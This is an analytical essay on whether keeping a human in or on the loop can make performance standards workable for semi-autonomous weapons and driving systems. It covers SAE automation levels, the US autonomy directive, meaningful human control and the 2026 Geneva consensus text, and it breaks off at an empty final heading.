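# Keeping a human in the loop as a way to regulate semi-autonomous weapons and driving systems

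## What "in the loop" means for a weapon and for a car

A semi-autonomous system performs some critical functions itself and leaves a person to perform the others or supervise them all. For a weapon, the critical functions are choosing a target and attacking it. For a car, they are steering, controlling speed and watching the road. A missile that homes in on an aircraft selected by a pilot is semi-autonomous, and so is a car that keeps its lane on a motorway while the driver supervises.

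Government policies on semi-autonomous weapons and driving systems often call for a "human in the loop", partly because a person may recognise a situation in which nobody tested the machine. But people use the phrase for very different arrangements, from a soldier who must press a button before each shot to a driver who only has to monitor the car.

### The loop and the person's place in it

Engineers describe control as a cycle. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. For weapons and cars, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) uses a four-step version: observe, orient, decide and act. To orient is to judge what the observations mean. The action changes the scene, and the cycle starts again. The more of these steps a machine can carry out without a person, the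 more autonomous it is.

A person's share of control can differ from one function to the next, so a single label for the whole machine hides these differences. Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon into four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. A precision-guided munition flies and detonates by itself, but a person chooses its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds targets with motion detectors, but a person fires it.

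A person can stand in three places relative to the cycle:

- **Human in the loop:** the machine cannot complete a critical action without a person's input or approval.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- **Human out of the loop:** a person sets limits beforehand (where the machine may operate, for how long, against what) and the machine then runs inside them with nobody supervising.

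If the person falls asleep, a machine with a human in the loop stops at the next point where it needs approval, while one with a human on the loop keeps going.

### A weapon: the air-defence battery

An air-defense battery that shoots down incoming rockets and aircraft has a radar, a computer and launchers. In manual mode, the crew reads the radar picture, decides which objects are hostile, assigns a launcher and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the computer sorts the objects, ranks them by threat and prepares the shot, then waits for an operator to consent, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer goes through the same steps and fires as soon as an object meets its criteria, unless the operator, who is now on the loop, stops it. If the crew leaves the console while the battery is in automatic mode, nobody is in or on the loop, and only the limits the crew set earlier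 constrain the battery.

The operator can move from one role to another by changing a setting on the same hardware, which makes it hard to classify weapons by type. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons fit several of the official US definitions, depending on the mode. Its example is C-RAM, a system for shooting down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

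Those definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". "Select" here means only identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can intervene and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

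A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The system itself can find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

The classification then depends largely on what counts as a specific group. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks and a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a model of tank does not qualify. So a missile is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against four tanks on a certain road, and autonomous if the operator sends it to search an area for any tank of a certain model, even if the hardware is identical.

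"Fire and forget" missiles are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Some lock on to a target only after launch, when the operator can no longer intervene. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. The operator's part in the loop ends at launch, and hitting the right target then depends on how well the operator predicted what the seeker would find.

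The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the directive's categories to the popular phrases. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised ones a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones a human out of the loop. It says the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Simple machines can therefore count as autonomous, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition includes mundane platforms that have existed for decades.

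These terms can confuse readers. An air-defence battery running in automatic mode while a crew watches it is an autonomous weapon in the directive's terms, but it is semi-autonomous in the broader sense that also covers cars, because a person supervises it.

The directive's wording may also change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. A month later, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a debate in which there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

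### A car: from cruise control to robotaxi

Road regulators and carmakers have a more settled scheme. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its document J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (current edition 2021). The levels divide up what SAE calls the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task does not include deciding where or when to go.

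| Level and SAE name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system cannot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | A car that only gives collision warnings |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver, without waiting for a prompt | Adaptive cruise control with lane-centring |
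| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, when the system issues a request | A system that drives in motorway traffic jams |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Robotaxi |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | A car that can drive wherever a person could |

A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip, much as the battery changes modes. A driver on a motorway who switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, is using a Level 1 feature. Adding lane-centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, raises the level to 2.

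Levels 2 and 3 differ in who has to watch the road, though they can feel much alike from the driver's seat. In both, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, and the person does very little. Under partial automation (Level 2), the driver must always watch the road. The system may miss a stopped lorry or respond to it wrongly, and may give no sign that it has. In SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver supervises the system, intervenes as necessary and performs the whole driving task immediately "whenever required or desired". Many carmakers therefore fit a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issues warnings if not.

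Under conditional automation (Level 3), the system drives and watches the road, but only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. The person, whom SAE calls the "fallback-ready user", may look away but must be able to drive when the system issues a request. The transfer of control from the system to the person is called a takeover.

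The earlier edition of SAE International's *J3016* (2016) treats driving and coping with a breakdown as separate abilities. A Level 3 system can do all the driving in its domain, but it needs a person in reserve because it may not always be able to bring the car to safety after a failure or when the car leaves that domain. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, has both abilities, so the people inside are passengers. A robotaxi may operate only in certain parts of certain cities, but when it meets something it cannot handle there, it has to reach a safe state by itself.

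The levels do not specify how well a car must drive. Two systems can both be correctly labeled Level 2 and still differ widely in what they detect.

### Loose talk about the loop

People often describe a Level 2 driver as "in the loop", but in the terms used for weapons that driver is on the loop, because the car steers and brakes without waiting for approval and keeps doing so if the driver looks at a phone. Some cars suggest a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it, and for that one action the driver is in the loop. Neither term fits well at Level 3, where the person doesn't have to watch while the system is driving, so they are more on call than on the loop.

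Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, calls phrases like "in the loop" "particularly unhelpful". When told that a human is in control of an automated vehicle, an engineer may picture sensors and actuators in a real-time loop, while a lawyer thinks of a principal delegating authority to an agent and the public imagines runaway cars. Smith points out that SAE deliberately avoided the general word "control" when it defined its levels of driving automation, and instead listed what the driver does and what the system does.

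Military terms have not been clarified in the same way. In July 2026 three members of Congress introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Under the strict definitions, approval and a human in the loop mean the same thing. Oversight is weaker, and because the bill requires only one of the three, a person who merely watches would seem to be enough.

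The Pentagon also uses the term inconsistently. Its revised targeting doctrine, as described in a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, correctly distinguishes today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, from future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Yet an official who commented on the same story said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Current US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) states that this does not mean a human must approve each shot, although readers can easily take it that way: a commander can assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate autonomously.

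A person can also be in the loop and contribute little. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to United Nations talks on the subject, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. But Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, say a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see can have meaningful control, even though all the pilot's information comes from sensors and computers. They require that the operator makes an informed, conscious decision, has enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to know that the attack is lawful, and is properly trained on a properly tested weapon.

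### What a rule takes for granted about the person

Most product regulation works through performance standards, which state how well a product must perform a given function under stated conditions. The product passes or fails a test of whether it meets the standard. For example, a standard might require a car to stop within a certain number of metres from a given speed on a dry road. This standard works because someone can write down the conditions under which the car must meet it.

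Context, the kind of situation one is in, is harder to write down. Context recognition means judging what the situation is and therefore whether the machine's present behaviour suits it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives examples from street fighting. A figure in a second-floor window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Drivers meet milder cases, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

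A person supervising a machine can supply this judgment only while paying attention to the right things. This requires vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long watch, and situational awareness, which means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. Supervisors can fail through overreliance, or complacency, which is trusting automation more than its reliability warrants and so failing to check it. They can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of looking for evidence themselves.

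A rule that relies on a human supervisor assumes that the person sees the problem, understands it and acts in time. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. In a 2009 incident in Afghanistan that involved no autonomous weapon, Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon and received reports of enemy movement from radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team. Everyone was paying attention, and there was time to give an order. But the reports together gave a false picture, the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

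Time pressure is greatest for people who are on the loop. A weapon that needs approval does not fire while the operator thinks, though the enemy may act in the meantime, but a car under partial automation keeps moving. At 110 kilometres an hour it covers about 30 metres a second, so if the driver takes three seconds to look up, understand what is wrong and reach for the brake, the car travels about 90 metres before it begins to slow.

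## The argument that a human makes performance standards usable

Road safety regulators test whether a car's brakes and other mechanical systems perform well enough, and they separately license the person who decides how to use them. David Danks and Alex John London, two philosophers then at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that this division fails when a machine takes over the driver's decisions. Regulators have no comparable way to examine the machine as a driver, London explained in Rea's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*, a university news story about the pair's 2017 article *Regulating Autonomous Systems*. They developed the argument in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018).

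Their target is the machine that works without a person, but the argument also gives a reason for keeping one:

1. A performance standard presupposes a defined context.
2. An autonomous system works out for itself which context it is in, and chooses its behaviour to match.
3. So nobody can state in advance the context in which the standard should hold, and the standard has nothing to fix on.
4. A person who recognises the context, and uses the machine only where it is suitable, restores what is missing.

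London and Danks defend the claims about standards and autonomous systems at length, but they mention only in passing, when describing how cruise control works, that a person can supply the context. They do not recommend supervision as the remedy, and would rather have regulators approve autonomous vehicles in stages, as they do new drugs. But treating a supervised machine as an ordinary product, with ordinary tests, makes sense only if the person can in fact supply the context.

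### From brakes to adaptive cruise control

According to *Navigating the governance challenges of disruptive technologies* (2023), the 2017 article gives a performance standard three parts: the purpose of the technology, how often and how well it must achieve that purpose, and the context in which it must do so. In a braking test, the purpose is to stop the car, and the standard might require it to stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 70 metres on each of six runs. The context is a level, dry track and a car with a specified load. An inspector can set up this test, and a second inspector should get the same result.

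The test doesn't cover ice, and it doesn't need to, because the driver sees the ice and slows down. Some components, such as an engine module, don't need a driver's judgment, because the other parts of the car largely determine the conditions in which they work.

Ordinary cruise control depends on the driver much more. A standard could require it to hold the set speed to within two kilometres an hour on slopes up to a certain steepness. A system could meet that standard and still be dangerous in dense traffic or on a wet bend, where no fixed speed is safe, so the driver has to keep judging whether the road and traffic suit a fixed speed.

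Adaptive cruise control takes over part of that judgment by slowing for the vehicle ahead. Testers can still write a standard that requires the car to keep a certain distance when a target vehicle ahead brakes at a certain rate. But the driver still decides when to switch the system on and watches it as conditions change. The driver must now also know something about the sensor, such as whether it will detect a motorcycle at the edge of the lane.

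An autonomous vehicle, as London and Danks define it, makes all of these judgments itself, and developers want such vehicles precisely for situations that nobody can specify beforehand. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation suggested developing new metrics, thresholds and test procedures for automated vehicles and adding them to the federal safety standards. London and Danks object that these would be more sophisticated versions of the braking test, which a vehicle passes or fails in a fixed context. They doubt that anyone can write a standard for recognising contexts.

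### A missile that works as specified and hits the wrong target

Anti-radiation missiles attack radar stations and jammers. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, they generally lock on to the strongest radio source in a cone ahead of them and cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. A standard could require the missile to hit the strongest source in nine out of ten launches from a certain distance, and engineers could check this on a firing range.

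The operator has to judge everything that the range leaves out, such as whether there is an airport radar in the area or whether there are civilians near the target radar. If the operator overlooks the airport, the missile may destroy the airport's radar and still meet the standard. *Reliability Standards* calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile in an unsuitable place.

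The same article shows that even a simple measure, such as how often a rifle jams, depends on context. A rifle may jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. The rate also depends on the user, since a trained marine regularly clears sand from the breach. A single reliability figure that leaves out the place and the user is therefore little help. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) applies the point to autonomous systems in general, saying that an argument that a system is safe is useful only for the environment and assumptions on which it is based. I know of no serious objection to this part of Danks and London's case.

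Danks applied the argument to weapons in Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*. Danks thinks engineers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at identifying their context or noticing when it has changed. The interview predates the recent advances in AI, so this view of what machines can recognise may be out of date. Danks wants a person to look at the weapon and its context and decide before the mission starts whether it should go ahead, because it may be impossible to recall the weapon afterwards.

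An operator who approves a launch can judge only the situation at that time. A driver using cruise control can check the road every second, but some weapons loiter over an area for a long time, and a bus full of civilians may arrive after the operator last checked. The operator's initial judgment can also be wrong. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes many incidents in which someone misinterpreted incomplete information about a suspected target and launched a weapon that killed civilians or friendly forces.

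### Seven questions about context

London and Danks list seven questions about how an autonomous vehicle identifies its context. Roadworks on a motorway can illustrate them.

They ask whether the set of contexts is closed or open-ended. A lorry that shuttles between two warehouses on a private road may face a short list of contexts. Public roads have roadworks, including some where a worker waves traffic through by hand and some that are only half cleared away, and it is hard to see where the list would end.

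Three of the questions are about telling contexts apart. The first is whether any features identify roadworks, and how reliably. Cones are a good sign, but a lorry may be carrying a stack of them. The second is how sensitive these features are to changes in the same place. The cones may stay out at night after the workers have gone home. The third is whether the features also identify roadworks in other environments. American roadworks signs are typically orange, while British ones are often red-bordered triangles, so a system that relied on orange would do badly in Britain.

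Another question is whether the sensors can detect the relevant features in all conditions, including cones in fog or against a low sun. The next is how reliably the car slows down and merges as the law and other drivers expect, once it has recognised the roadworks. The last is how quickly and safely it can correct itself if it has mistaken the roadworks for an ordinary queue.

London and Danks think performance standards presuppose satisfactory answers to all seven questions, though they don't claim that the questions are unanswerable. A human supervisor changes who has to answer them. An attentive driver can recognise roadworks even from clues that no engineer listed, so the car's own ability to identify contexts matters less. Testers can then check how the car behaves in a known context, which is what performance standards are good for. But recovery from a mistake now also depends on how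 soon the driver notices it, which no test of the car shows.

Licensing a learner driver doesn't require a list of every context either. The system assumes that people who know the rules and can drive round a simple course can cope with arbitrary traffic. This works tolerably well because examiners know a lot about people in general. Someone who recognises a stop sign in sunshine will recognise it in drizzle, or with a bit of tape on it. An examiner can't assume that a machine generalises in the same way. Danks told Increment that pieces of tape on a stop sign could make many vehicles' perception systems read it as a speed limit, though newer systems may not make that particular mistake.

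Testers can make up for some of this by examining the machine for much longer than they would examine any learner. London and Danks give little weight to claims that a vehicle has driven two million miles without an accident, because the figure doesn't show where or in what conditions it drove. Yet they would let a regulator set benchmarks such as accident rates, or hours of driving in various contexts without human intervention. So they object more to a single pass-or-fail test in a fixed context than to measuring performance.

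### Whether boundaries can replace the person

A regulator could also define the context by restricting where the machine works, which is the idea behind an operational design domain. For some machines this is enough. Singapore's standards for personal care robots, for example, distinguish restricted, safeguarded and protective-stop spaces. *Reliability Standards* gives the military example of an autonomous weapon that clears an enemy trench within a short period and a narrow area containing only a military installation. An artillery crew shelling the same trench would not make a new judgment between shells, so according to the article there is no clear need for a person to supervise the machine throughout.

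Naval guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper defend ships against incoming threats. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that operators set minimum and maximum values for properties such as speed and angle of approach, and the guns then engage any target within those limits. They will destroy friendly targets too, so the crew has to judge when it is safe to switch them on.

These guns are a problem for the claim that an autonomous system picks its own context. In automatic mode they fit the US definition of an autonomous weapon, but they cannot recognise what kind of situation they are in. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks use a narrower definition, which includes recognising and responding to shifts in context. They thought weapons that met this definition probably belonged to the near future. Many semi-autonomous systems have the same limitation as the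 guns. The driver of a partially automated car largely decides where to use the automation. The car's makers can specify a context for their tests, but they rely on the driver to keep the car within it.

Conditions on public roads are harder to limit than those in a trench. London and Danks imagine a delivery truck that carries packages from a freight terminal to a few depots along controlled roads, and an identical truck, with the same software, that delivers to any address in a city. They would have regulators assess the two separately, because the second truck must cope with a wider range of contexts. Even the first truck will sometimes encounter a closed road, so its developers must either enable it to take arbitrary detours or restrict its use further.

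Developers can look for such problems by testing many scenarios. The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise from a system's limitations even though no part has broken. Burton and McDermid (2023) explain in *Closing the gaps* that engineers following the standard search for "triggering conditions", which are situations that expose a limitation, such as lighting that interferes with a camera. The engineers deal with each condition by changing the design or restricting where the system may operate. They then argue that the conditions they haven't found are unlikely enough to be acceptable. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on what probability would be low enough, and that some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems. Complicated interactions between the surroundings and the state of the system are especially hard to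 predict.

In *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study of practitioners in automated driving, every interviewee said that defining the context involved too many uncertainties. Most, including all the function developers, also complained that negotiations over requirements lacked transparency.

A standard can therefore be usable without a person if it applies within a bounded domain, as with robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. But something must check that the vehicle is still within that domain. Software can easily check whether the car is on a motorway, but less easily whether a police officer is directing the traffic there. The domain will also include untested situations, which either the vehicle or a person must be able to handle safely.

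### Legal judgment in an attack

A weapon's operator may have to do more than recognise the context. The principle of distinction in the law of armed conflict allows attackers to target combatants and military objects, but not civilians or fighters who are out of action because they are wounded or have surrendered. Deciding whether a figure in a doorway is a fighter is context recognition. It can be very hard, but there is usually a correct answer.

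The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Two commanders can agree that four civilians live next to an ammunition store and still disagree about whether attacking it would be excessive. The answer also depends on facts that no sensor at the scene could detect, such as how much the ammunition matters to the enemy's plans.

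*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* contrasts people, whom the law can hold accountable for acting on their own judgment, with machines, whose designers must specify unambiguously the conditions for each action. It concludes that there are serious doubts about whether autonomous weapons can be lawful. Burton and McDermid describe a related problem, the "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. One cause is the transfer of decisions to a system that lacks a person's understanding of the context.

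A commander can weigh the expected harm against the advantage before the attack, as with the trench, and need not watch the weapon throughout, provided that the judgment still holds when the weapon strikes. But the need for this judgment makes the case for human control of weapons broader than the argument about performance standards. Even if machines could recognise every context perfectly, so that a car hardly needed a supervisor, a commander would still have to decide whether an attack was worth the harm. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, separately examines legal, ethical and operational grounds for human control.

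Driving also calls for some judgment of this kind, though much less is at stake. Schraagen describes the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left across the oncoming lane as soon as the light turns green, if the oncoming driver allows it. Such habits are often against the rules but keep traffic moving. A self-driving car would have to distinguish them from bad driving and judge whether a particular driver was abusing them.

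### What a driving licence shows

People are good at judging what other road users will do, and licensed drivers do it every day. In another of Schraagen's examples, a cyclist approaches fast from the left and avoids eye contact, so the driver waits despite having the right of way. If the cyclist looks at the driver and slows down, the driver may go ahead slowly or wave the cyclist through.

A candidate in a driving test steers, brakes and observes continuously, and the examiner sees the result. The test does not include sitting for two hours while the car drives itself and then catching its one mistake. Licensing already relies on the assumption that a short test predicts how someone will cope on any road. Treating a licence as proof of fitness to supervise adds the further assumption that people who can drive can also watch a machine drive.

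Unlike an ordinary driver, a supervisor also needs to know which situations are hard for the particular machine, and these may be easy for a person. A driver who sees a stopped lorry on a clear day has no reason to think it is hard to detect, and may not realise that the car has missed it until the car fails to slow down. Danks told Increment that developers should be asking how to tell users where a system will work and where it probably won't. *Reliability Standards* makes a similar point using the example of a dog, whose behaviour may be easy for its owner to predict but baffling to a stranger. Armed forces can train operators on the weapon they will use, whereas someone who earned a licence in a car without automation can buy one with it and drive it without further training.

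A U.S. Air Force report on autonomy, which draws on about four decades of research, lists two difficulties. It is hard to write software robust enough to work without human oversight, and automation lowers the situational awareness of the people who oversee it. If both are true, these systems need human supervisors but also make them less able to supervise.

### An illustrative model of the harm that tests miss

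A little arithmetic shows why this matters for performance standards. Suppose that a car sometimes meets a situation outside the context in which anyone tested it, and that it then does something dangerous. If the person notices in time, nothing happens. If the person misses it, there is a crash. Then:

crashes per trip = dangerous events per trip × share of events the person misses

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

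| Dangerous events | Share missed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 trips | 10% | 1 per 10,000 trips |
| 1 per 5,000 trips | 10% | 1 per 50,000 trips |
| 1 per 5,000 trips | 50% | 1 per 10,000 trips |
| 1 per 20,000 trips | 100% | 1 per 20,000 trips |

Suppose the maker improves the car so that dangerous events happen a fifth as often. If drivers stay as attentive as before, crashes also happen a fifth as often. But if drivers come to trust the car and miss half of the events instead of a tenth, the crash rate stays the same. A performance standard for the car can't distinguish these outcomes because it doesn't measure the share of events that drivers miss or how that share changes as the car improves.

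The model treats all events as equally severe and ignores drivers who intervene when they don't need to. It also leaves out the possibility that the events remaining after an improvement may be stranger than the ones the maker fixed, and so easier or harder for a person to spot.

Still, there is a limit to how much inattention can undo. Drivers who miss 10% of dangerous events at the start can get at most ten times worse, because they would then miss every event. Once dangerous events become more than ten times rarer, the car is safer than it was even if nobody is watching, as in the last row of the table. If the improvement is smaller, whether the car is safer depends on how many events the drivers miss.

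## What weapons and driving rules ask of the human

Regulators who rely on a human supervisor can test both the machine and the person's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. The main rules on weapons and cars describe the person's job and usually require tests of the machine, some of them demanding, but they contain almost no tests of whether people can do the job.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish two kinds of human control. Direct control is a person's ability to operate the machine or override it while it is working. Indirect control comes from the machine's design, which engineers test beforehand until other people can trust the machine to behave predictably within set limits. Officials use "human control" for both, which explains some of the disagreement about weapons.

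### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase was in the first version, from 2012, and remains in the 2023 revision. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, US officials avoid the word "control" because they find it misleading and too restrictive. The word may suggest that a weapon is a mere tool that depends on constant human input. In the US view, people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, and automation can then carry out their decisions.

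The 2012 directive also required some direct control. A weapon had to complete its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to break off or request further input from the operator. Firlej and Taeihagh call this "finger on the button" control and found no guidance on when or how an operator should use it.

Two imaginary weapons illustrate the gap. For each, a person frames the mission and the weapon then picks the specific target. After that, nobody can override weapon A, while the operator of weapon B has a very short time to override it. Weapon B therefore has a human on the loop, but the veto is useful only if the operator can work out in that time that the engagement has gone wrong. The directive sets no minimum time.

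It is more specific about the machine. Engineers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specification, validate that they do the job, and then test the whole system in realistic conditions. Lawyers also check whether a treaty or customary rule prohibits the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering in normal use, and whether it is by nature indiscriminate. They can approve it on conditions, such as limits on its use or extra training.

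Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons are exempt partly because a person supervises them, although that person may have only a few seconds to respond to an incoming rocket.

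The tests had limits. Firlej and Taeihagh cite a 2013 Pentagon plan that found existing test ranges adequate for systems with "very limited autonomous capabilities", and a later study that found conventional testing inadequate for software that learns and adapts. Testing may have improved since then. Firlej and Taeihagh also read the 2012 directive as allowing a senior official to waive the testing requirements, and even the operator's ability to intervene, for "urgent military operational need", which the directive did not define. Only the legal review could not be waived. That review can establish that a weapon is lawful in normal use, but it can't show whether an operator would stop the weapon in an abnormal situation.

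The directive calls for operator training, doctrine, and controls that a trained person can readily understand. Realistic trials normally involve military crews, so they may also reveal that people misread a display or react too late. But the directive doesn't specify how often a crew must catch a wrong engagement, or whether anyone should measure this at the end of a long, quiet watch. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could change any of these provisions.

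### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The fullest early account of it is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates by Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of the campaign organisation Article 36. They start from two premises that they expect most people to accept. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is going on, doesn't really have control.

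They then list what control over any technology requires:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It should fail gracefully, and users should be able to find out why it did what it did.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
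- Someone is accountable, including the organisations that made the system as well as the person who used it.

Roff and Moyes accept that some systems work faster than people can, and in those cases they allow another system or process to meet the requirement for intervention. "Timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could therefore meet the requirement even if no human could react fast enough.

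Roff and Moyes are stricter about where in the chain of command human control must lie. They start from the law of armed conflict, which obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians, and infer that a person must make a legal judgment about each attack, at the tactical level. In their view, a general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks within it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order.

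Nobody has defined how large an attack is. One attack can involve several shots at several objects. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon after every radar of a certain type across a province, that could count as one attack or fifty. If it counts as one, the commander makes a single judgment about places that may have little in common. Roff and Moyes want an explicit requirement of human control partly to prevent "attack" from being interpreted this broadly.

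The user's information is the item on Roff and Moyes's list that comes closest to the context recognition on which performance standards rely. An examiner could test it by asking an operator before launch what the weapon's sensors respond to and where the nearest civilian radar is. But Roff and Moyes don't propose such a test or say how much information is enough. They regard the threshold as a political choice, so their account can guide what a rule should cover but can't be used as it stands to pass or fail anyone.

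### The consensus text of September 2026

Governments have been discussing these ideas in Geneva for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus. On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, a group of governmental experts finished three years of work by agreeing on a set of "elements" for a future instrument. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

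The states first had to agree on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A United Nations transcript shows that on the last day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the final wording. Under that understanding, a system's capability determines whether it fits the description, whatever its designers' purpose. A weapon fits if the people planning the attack choose only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members of the class to attack, but not if they choose a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. The US directive draws a similar line between any tank of a certain model and four particular tanks.

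The provisions on the human role were harder to settle, and even the word order mattered. The July draft called for "human judgement and control", and the final text refers to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate on this change. Israel supported the new order because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously while it operates. The UK argued that human mechanisms are only one part of how armed forces control a weapon. Portugal said that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

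Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that constant human control contradicted the idea of autonomy. It also objected that such control was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The second objection is about what people are able to do, which is rare in these negotiations. One could also use it against the weapon, or at least against counting the person at the console as a safeguard.

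The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, took a position between the two. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. An air-defence crew can do this by setting limits before switching to automatic mode. The final text allows this approach. According to Italy's statement in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it recognises that people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh had warned that these words could reduce the human role to something remote or procedural.

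Indirect control relies more on the machine. If nobody can step in during an attack, the user has to know beforehand what the weapon will do. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the July draft addressed this by requiring tests in realistic and varied environments. The draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC called these requirements essential to making human control meaningful.

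Much of this was cut in the final week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. At the later United Nations meeting, France listed several subjects that the text still lacked, including the technical characteristics of tests and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

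In den Bosch told the same meeting that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. But that requirement is hard to turn into a test without an agreed measure of how predictable or reliable the weapon must be. The states kept the human's role in the text but dropped much of the vocabulary they would need to check whether the weapon is trustworthy.

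### Should the rules be binding?

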